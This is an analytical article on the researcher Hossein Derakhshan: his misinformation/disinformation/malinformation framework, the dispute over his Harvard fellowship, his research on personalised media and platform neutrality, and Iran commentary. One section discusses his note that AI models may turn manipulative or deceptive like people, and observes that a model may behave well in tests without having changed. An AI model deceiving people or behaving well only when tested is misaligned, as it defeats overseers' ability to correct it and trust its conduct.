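In 2017 Derakhshan wrote *Information Disorder*, a report on the false and harmful material that platforms spread, for the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation. His co-author, Claire Wardle, led the nonprofit First Draft and was a research fellow at Harvard's Shorenstein Center on Media, Politics and Public Policy. They rejected the term "fake news" as too crude, since much of the material was not news at all, such as the Russian advertisements that the US Congress was then examining. They also objected that politicians had begun to use the term to attack the press and justify censorship.

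Wardle and Derakhshan asked whether a message is false and whether someone intends it to cause harm. They took their examples from the 2017 French presidential election.

| Type | False? | Meant to harm? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation | Yes | No | Rumours after an attack on the Champs-Élysées that a second police officer had died |
| Disinformation | Yes | Yes | A forged version of the Belgian newspaper Le Soir, with a story that Saudi Arabia was funding Emmanuel Macron |
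| Malinformation | No | Yes | Emails from Macron's campaign that hackers leaked just before the final vote |

Some false stories don't fit these categories well. A person who invents stories to earn advertising money knows they are false but may not want to hurt anyone, so the stories are neither honest mistakes nor clearly disinformation. Wardle and Derakhshan did list financial motives for creating such content, along with political, psychological and social ones.

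The report divides the life of a message into three phases, which are creation, production (turning it into an article, image or video) and distribution. In each phase, researchers should examine the agent, the message and the interpreter. The agent is whoever acts, and researchers should ask about their motive, organisation and intended audience. They should examine the message's form, target and accuracy. The interpreter is the person who receives the message and may believe it, reject it or pass it on.

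Separating the phases matters because different people often carry them out. The official who plans a propaganda campaign may have political aims, while the low-paid worker who posts its messages wants a wage. An interpreter who shares a message becomes an agent with another motive, and a newspaper that reports on it may start the process again.

In an article that November, Derakhshan and Wardle examined why people share stories, drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared everyday life to theatre. Before social media, only family and close friends knew what a person read. Now many people can see what others like and follow, so these choices have become a performance that signals class, politics and group membership. Someone may share a story to show agreement with its sentiment without caring much whether it is true.

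They concluded that labels on disputed content don't address why people use news, because they are based on the assumption that people use it to gather facts. They cited the media scholar James Carey, who compared reading a newspaper to attending a mass, where a view of the world is "portrayed and confirmed". The usual advice to follow people with different views has a similar weakness, because friends can see whom a person follows and may want an explanation.

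The argument is more persuasive about why people share than about labels. If sharing is a performance, a visible warning could discourage it by making the sharer look foolish, even if nobody learns anything from the warning. Wardle and Derakhshan did not test this in the article.

### The trouble with "malinformation"

Reference works often credit Derakhshan alone with coining "malinformation". Their evidence is the 2017 report he wrote with Wardle, which does not show which of them coined it. It is safer to credit both with introducing the word into the debate about disinformation.

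Malinformation is the most controversial of the three categories because the information in it is genuine. In 2023 Jacob Sullum of the American magazine Reason described it as "true but inconvenient", and other critics warned that the category could justify suppressing accurate statements by people with unpopular views. The worry became more concrete when the US government's cybersecurity agency adopted the term. Its definition covers facts used out of context to mislead, harm or manipulate, which is broader than the report's test of intent to harm. Officials who apply either definition have to judge a speaker's motives, and politicians will readily call a true story malicious if it embarrasses them.

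In a 2023 interview, Derakhshan gave a much narrower example, revenge porn, where making a private image public is itself the sign of malicious intent. He and Wardle had also limited the category in a 2018 UNESCO handbook for journalism teachers, where their example was a report that reveals someone's sexual orientation without a public-interest justification. A public-interest test would protect most whistleblowers and investigative reporters, but the critics mainly fear that the state would be the one to apply it.

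Wardle later argued in *Misunderstanding Misinformation* (2023) that researchers had focused too narrowly on problematic content and neglected the people who share it and the information those people need. Her argument is closer to the 2017 argument about performance than to the three categories, though it does not answer the objection about censorship.

### The fellowships and the decline of news

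On 11 January 2018 the Shorenstein Center announced a fellowship for Derakhshan with the center and the MIT Media Lab. The Council of Europe had published *Information Disorder* the previous year. According to the Shorenstein Center's *Hossein Derakshahn*, he worked there on alternative futures for journalism, information disorder and alternative algorithms.

His main question was why people were losing interest in news. Journalists usually blamed failing business models, poor quality, lost trust or social media. Reading Carey, who treated news as something with a history, led Derakhshan to consider whether news, after two centuries, might have lost its relevance and functions for young middle-class people almost everywhere, with India among the few exceptions. He published the idea in May 2018 as "Face It, You Just Don't Care About the News Anymore", and asked whether democracy could thrive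 with journalism that is not news.

If he is right, publishers will not win these readers back by fixing their finances or their reputation. But the idea does not fit easily with his article of six months earlier, because people who share news to show who they are have found a use for it, even if editors did not intend it. Perhaps news has lost its older function of informing people but kept its social one, which would reconcile the two arguments.

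### The dispute over the Harvard appointment

The appointment angered many Iranians abroad. A petition of 20 January 2018, *Harvard’s Shorenstein center to revoke Hossein Derakhshan’s fellowship*, attracted 1,334 supporters. In the Boston Globe on 1 February, the writer Roya Hakakian and Daniel Jafari accused Derakhshan of framing two scholars Iran had detained, Ramin Jahanbegloo and Haleh Esfandiari. The longest set of accusations appeared on Journalism Is Not A Crime, in a report by the news site IranWire. IranWire’s founder, the journalist Maziar Bahari, was one of the accusers, so the report was not independent of the dispute.

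Derakhshan's article about Ramin Jahanbegloo, an Iranian-Canadian philosopher, survives. Iran arrested Jahanbegloo in April 2006 and released him on bail on 30 August. He then told an Iranian news agency that American think-tanks had supported his research, that the people most interested in it had turned out to be intelligence and State Department officials, and that he regretted having been deceived. Five days after the release, Derakhshan wrote in *Ramin Jahanbegloo* that this account was coherent enough "to rule out the possibility" that interrogators had imposed it. He also argued that forced confessions no longer made sense because Iran had dismantled the unofficial security units responsible for earlier abuses. He said Jahanbegloo had "indirectly" helped American plans for regime change, and praised him for admitting the mistake.

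Danny Postel, a senior editor of openDemocracy, which had published the article, attacked it in *Ramin Jahanbegloo, Hossein Derakhshan and openDemocracy*. He asked how Derakhshan could know that nobody had coerced the statement. That objection is hard to answer, since a man on bail has good reason to sound coherent, and Jahanbegloo later said on Canadian television that he had suffered psychological torture in Evin. Derakhshan told a judge in 2009 that he, too, had confessed under pressure. Postel also wrote that Derakhshan thought Jahanbegloo belonged in prison, which the article does not say.

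Later posts were harsher, if IranWire quotes them accurately. IranWire reports that after the television interview, Derakhshan mocked Jahanbegloo for hiding that he had received money from the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a foundation that the US Congress funds, and defended Jahanbegloo's imprisonment as the act of a "sovereign country".

Haleh Esfandiari directed the Middle East programme at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington when Iran detained her in 2007. IranWire quotes Derakhshan as writing that she did not deserve to be a "symbolic victim", and that anyone with "any ties" to NED deserved to be "charged and fairly and justly prosecuted". He reportedly considered her treatment fair and legal, apart from the withholding of her passport. IranWire dates the post to August 2008, a few months after her arrest, but August 2007 is more likely because SourceWatch's *Haleh Esfandiari*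 dates the arrest to May 2007. SourceWatch also lists an NED fellowship she held from February to June 1995, which by Derakhshan's standard would have justified prosecuting her.

The petition alleged that his writing had endangered both scholars while Iran was holding them, but the openDemocracy article came out while Jahanbegloo was free on bail. The Intelligence Ministry had itself publicly tied Esfandiari to American efforts to influence Iran, and Jahanbegloo to NED. Derakhshan therefore seems to have repeated an official accusation, though he may have lent it credibility. Jahanbegloo wrote to Harvard that Derakhshan's writings had put many Iranians at risk, and accused him of working closely with the security forces.

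There is much less evidence for the allegation of collaboration than for the complaints about the posts. Bahari, whom the Revolutionary Guards arrested in 2009, told IranWire that his interrogator had asked detailed questions about the British magazine New Statesman, for which Bahari had edited an Iran section. Derakhshan had criticised that section on his blog, and Bahari suspected him of helping the interrogators from inside Evin. But Bahari also believed the interrogators had been reading the blog, which could explain the questions just as well, and he acknowledged that there was "no real proof". IranWire's other sources for the claim were mostly anonymous. Derakhshan did not respond to IranWire's request for comment, but in a May 2017 blog post he had denied being a security agent and said people had spread the claim for almost fifteen years without evidence.

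IranWire also reported that in May 2008 Derakhshan revealed the identity of a dissident in Canada who blogged as Kamangir. One of its sources said this probably endangered the blogger's family. That December, Kamangir nevertheless published the letter in which Iranian bloggers demanded Derakhshan's release.

Harvard kept the appointment. Nicco Mele, the Shorenstein Center's director, said that Derakhshan's work there had nothing to do with Iranian politics and called his research on digital platforms "genuinely important". In May 2018 Bahari, Hakakian, Jahanbegloo and four others protested to the Canadian Journalism Foundation, which had put Derakhshan on a panel about trust in the media. In their letter, which Shahrvand (2018) published, they alleged that Iranian agents had cited his writings to justify jailing people in at least three cases, but they did not name the cases. They also said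 that he had never promoted democracy or human rights, which is hard to reconcile with his Reformist journalism and his campaign against internet censorship.

Derakhshan replied in an undated statement on his website that he was the target of a "politically-motivated disinformation campaign" for criticising hawkish policies towards Iran. He wrote that the Iranian state had used his old blog to take six years of his life, and that some of its opponents were now using the same archive to destroy the rest. He said that he wanted a secular, open and just Iran that tolerates dissent, but believed that change had to come from within. He did not mention Jahanbegloo or Esfandiari, and he neither disputed nor withdrew what he had written about them.

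## Research on personalised media and views on AI

After his Harvard fellowship, Derakhshan went to the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE), where he completed a master's degree in Data and Society in the media and communications department in 2019. He then began a doctorate in the same department on the everyday experience of mass personalisation, in which automated systems use data about millions of users to select different content for each of them. LSE still listed him as a doctoral researcher in June 2026, and according to the *Biography* on his own website he was "currently completing" the degree that August, so he had probably not finished. His Al Jazeera author biography describes him as a researcher at King's College London working on the social consequences of AI-driven, personalised media. The other two biographies don't mention King's, so the post may be recent,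 or one of the three may be out of date.

### Prime time after television

For his master's dissertation, "Post-Television Prime Time", Derakhshan asked what had become of prime time, the evening hours when much of a country used to watch the same few channels. He chose participants who suited the question (purposive sampling) and interviewed them in depth about their phones and other mobile devices. He also held brief think-aloud sessions, in which people describe what they are doing as they do it. He sorted the material into daily routines, shared routines and meanings, with smaller themes such as notifications and stigma.

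Derakhshan found that mobile devices had brought new routines, but that people used them in much the same way as television, and the habit meant much the same to them. The main change was that several scattered prime times had emerged, while the single one seemed to have faded. Interviews like these can uncover habits that a survey would miss, but they cannot show how common those habits are, and he called for wider research with more direct observation.

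After his dissertation on when people look at their screens, Derakhshan turned to what they see there. People looking at the same moment may see entirely different things.

### The solitary confinement argument

In a 2021 essay for Tank, Derakhshan described what he thinks people lose when they no longer see the same things. His biography names another version of the essay as a summary of his doctoral project. The Tank essay begins in Evin, where guards and interrogators had told him that nobody on his ward got books or newspapers. He believed them, though he had a Quran. Then he heard a newspaper rustling two cells away, through the ventilation shafts that linked the cells. Every prisoner there wore the same grey polyester uniform and exercised blindfolded. He learned only from the sound of the newspaper that others were getting something he was not, and he writes that this injustice felt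 the harshest of all.

He concludes that people cannot recognise unfair treatment unless they know how others are treated, and he asks what would have happened without the shafts. Marketers once dreamed of a "market of one", and platforms achieved it by dividing consumers into ever smaller groups and predicting what each would want. Derakhshan believes that many politicians now want a "society of one", where similar predictions decide who gets a loan or how much someone pays for health insurance. In such a society, people could not tell whether the police, the courts or their employers were treating them fairly. He points out that many companies would face a revolt if everyone's salary became known.

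He also expects trust and autonomy to suffer. Confidence in science or the law depends on other people sharing it, just as few passengers would board an empty plane run by an unknown airline. Governments that could predict each person's health costs or productivity might see less reason to give everyone equal rights. A politician could campaign as a racist to racist voters and as an anti-racist to everyone else.

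Derakhshan calls all this the "mass personalisation of truth". He distinguishes truth from reality, which he defines as what a person reads, eats or watches at the moment. Truth, for him, is the lasting, shared "gut feeling" about how things are, and it involves the body as well as the mind. That is why he worries about headphones, which make sound private even on a crowded train.

Derakhshan accepts that researchers have discredited the "filter bubble", the idea that algorithms confine people to opinions they already hold, and he does not rely on it. He also accepts that people come across a range of views and are fairly open to some of them. This weakens the prison comparison, because people can still find out what others see. Derakhshan even suggests asking a loved one what advertisements they see. The prison comparison works better for loans, insurance and pay, where people seldom learn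 what others were offered. Even there, a regulator with access to the records could compare the offers for them, a possibility he does not discuss.

His claims about prediction also go well beyond his figures. He writes, without naming a source, that personalisation raises companies' revenue by 5 to 15 per cent and accounts for nearly 60 per cent of Amazon's "sale conversions". His argument about autonomy requires companies to know most of a person's future actions "with a low margin of error", and gains of that size fall far short of showing that they do.

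### Studying feeds by swapping accounts

Personalisation also makes media harder to study. Two viewers may interpret a film differently, but a researcher can watch the same film. In a post for LSE's media blog, Derakhshan points out that this is impossible with an Instagram feed, which differs between users and from moment to moment. Generative AI also changes the content of individual items, not just their selection and order. He says advertisers already show the same product to different people in different ways.

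Many scholars have responded by studying the algorithms, which Derakhshan considers a mistake. He thinks algorithms are invisible to users in the way electricity is. Users can talk about a toaster but have little to say about electricity. They also can't separate an algorithm from the rest of the app. He instead proposes studying what platforms do, and divides this into datafication, which describes the user's present, and personalisation, which acts on the near future. Each has two steps, which he illustrates with a 47-year-old man in north London scrolling through Instagram.

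| Step | What the platform does | Derakhshan's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance | Turns behaviour into data | It records that the man paused on a post about a conference and visited several clothes shops last week |
| Categorisation | Links the pieces of data | It classes him as a conference-goer interested in shirts |
| Prediction | Extends the categories into the future | It expects him to travel soon and to buy from Italian brands |
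| Allocation | Applies the prediction to his life | It shows him an Italian shirt on sale, and he buys it |

These steps happen almost simultaneously, and people rarely notice them. To make them noticeable, Derakhshan used the breaching experiment, a method that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel developed in the 1960s. The researcher breaks an unspoken rule, for example by standing too close to someone in a lift, haggling over a fixed price in a supermarket or giving a long, serious answer to "How are you?" The researcher then observes the confusion that follows, which shows what everyone had been taking for granted. Breaching experiments are demonstrations, since they do not try to measure cause and effect.

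For his doctorate, Derakhshan gives participants anonymous Spotify accounts trained by other people's listening. He interviews them while they use these accounts and again after they get their own back, a few weeks later. On the borrowed account, the home page looks unfamiliar and their usual playlists are missing, so they have to make it their own. They imagine the account's owner and may even want to meet them. When they return to their own accounts, they come across things they had forgotten or no longer like. The swap gives them a sense of what someone else is getting, roughly as the ventilation shaft did for Derakhshan.

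The method has a drawback, because a borrowed account changes many things at once. Someone who dislikes it may miss their saved playlists or may not share the other person's taste, and neither reaction reveals much about the algorithm. Derakhshan would probably reply that users never experience the algorithm separately. That is a reasonable answer if he wants to understand the experience of using Spotify, but it would not help anyone decide which part of the service to change.

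His claim that algorithms are invisible may also be too strong. *An algorithmic event* (2025) examined Spotify Wrapped, the company's annual summary of each user's listening, and found that participants were "deeply attuned to the algorithmic and commercial forces of streaming". But Wrapped puts Spotify's data on display, and users may think about it much less during the rest of the year.

### Platform neutrality

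Derakhshan proposes platform neutrality as a remedy. Platforms would have to separate their core code, algorithms and user data, both legally and technically, so that users could choose other companies' algorithms. He compares the core code to a computer's hardware, the algorithms to its operating system and the user data to its software. He says that separating those three layers in the 1990s completely changed personal computing.

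Derakhshan uses maps as an example. Google or Apple would still supply the map, but another company could sell a plug-in that chose the routes. One plug-in might favour routes with lower emissions, another streets that are safer at night, and a third routes past local shops. Similarly, parents could buy a newsfeed algorithm for Facebook or Instagram that showed what it prioritised and let them adjust their children's feeds. He expects competition among such products to resolve concerns about monopoly, transparency, accountability and privacy.

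Other scholars use the term "platform neutrality" differently. Pasquale's *Platform Neutrality* addresses large platforms that block or marginalise speakers, while Stolz's *Platform Neutrality and the Global Balance of Powers* derives the idea from the neutrality of states. Neither definition centres on a market in algorithms. But Derakhshan's interest in new rules is not unusual. Mansell and Steinmueller's *Denaturalizing Digital Platforms* (2022) also finds limitations in current policy responses to the harms of platforms' data practices.

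The history of personal computers is less encouraging than Derakhshan suggests. Buyers could choose among many makers of hardware and software in the 1990s, but most used Microsoft's operating system, and in 1998 the US government sued the company for abusing its monopoly. In his comparison, the operating system corresponds to the algorithms, which he wants to open to competition. User data is also a poor match for software, because people can't replace their own history the way they can replace a program.

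Privacy may be the hardest problem. To personalise a feed, an outside company needs information about the user, and often about the user's friends. Facebook once let outside apps collect data about users' friends, and one of them passed information on up to 87 million people to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A platform could reduce the risk by running the outside algorithm on its own computers and keeping the data there, but users would then have to trust the platform again.

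Social networks also cover the cost of storing and delivering posts mostly by selling advertisements, so a feed that showed fewer of them, or that people spent less time on, would reduce the platform's income. If outside companies charged for better feeds, many users would probably keep the free one. Even free alternatives might attract few people, since most leave default settings alone. Since 2023, the social network Bluesky has let users choose feeds made by others, which shows the idea is technically feasible. But Bluesky was designed for this and its posts are public, so it avoids much of the difficulty of opening up Facebook.

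Platform neutrality also conflicts with the solitary confinement argument. It would give people more control over what they see, and so more autonomy, but it would do little to restore shared experience. It might even reduce it further if neighbours began using different algorithms as well as different data. One of Derakhshan's own examples of a plug-in, for maps, would send people down streets that need more traffic to become safer. The neighbourhood would benefit, but a person walking home at night would have little reason to buy it.

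### "AI is ambivalent as humans"

Derakhshan has written much less about AI models as possible dangers in themselves. His main statement is "AI is ambivalent as humans", an undated note of four short paragraphs in which "ambivalent" means morally mixed. He probably wrote it between 2022 and March 2026, because on his website it comes after the platform neutrality proposal, which cites work from 2022, and before an article from March 2026.

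He argues that if AI turns out to be manipulative, deceptive or destructive, it will only have become like people. Established democracies with educated populations still produce leaders such as Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro, so he sees no reason to expect AI models to be innocent. He expects thousands or even millions of models, made and trained in different ways, to live among humans in future societies. People keep order through education, socialisation, law enforcement and correction, and he thinks AI systems will need similar processes. He does not guarantee that these will prevent models from lying, cheating or stealing.

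In the note, Derakhshan sensibly expects no single cure, but the comparison between models and people fails in several ways. A dishonest person is only one person, whereas a company can run many copies of a model at once, all with the same fault. Having many models would therefore offer less protection than Derakhshan implies if most people used copies of only a few. Human institutions also rely on limits to how much one person can do before others notice.

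Retraining has an advantage over schooling in some ways, because a developer can change all the copies of a model it runs at once. But the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, and a model may behave well in tests without having changed as intended. Law enforcement is even harder to apply to AI. Fines and prison deter people who have money and freedom to lose, but it is unclear what would deter a model. Courts can punish the company that built or used the model, but Derakhshan does not say who should be responsible. His note, which he presents as a brief comment, has no references or detailed proposals.

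### Commentary on Iran

Derakhshan has also returned to writing about Iranian politics. In "Rouhani's Last Blow", from early 2018, he interpreted that winter's protests as part of a struggle over who would succeed Khamenei. He considered the moderate president, Hassan Rouhani, a strong contender, and thought hardliners wanted to disillusion Rouhani's middle-class supporters before the 2021 election. The hardliners won that election after officials barred Ali Larijani, whom Derakhshan had named as the rumoured moderate candidate. In *Iran's Weapon of Mass Disruption*, an essay from the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to JURIST, he argued that control of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea route out of the Persian Gulf, could replace the nuclear programme as Iran's main deterrent. He argued that this change would remove the hardliners' excuse for purging moderates, free Iran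 from sanctions, raise money through levies and gradually ease Israel's fears. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How the Strait of Hormuz will change Iran’s regime* (2026) agreed that Iran had applied pressure effectively and at little military cost, but said it had "wrecked" its connections with almost all the Gulf Arab states, a consequence Derakhshan had not considered. According to Saikal's *US and Iran are back at war* (2026), control of the strait had become the main dispute between Iran and the United States by July, and Trump had ended the ceasefire and renewed a blockade of Iranian ports. Derakhshan was right about the strait's power, but by then it had not brought Iran peace or economic relief.
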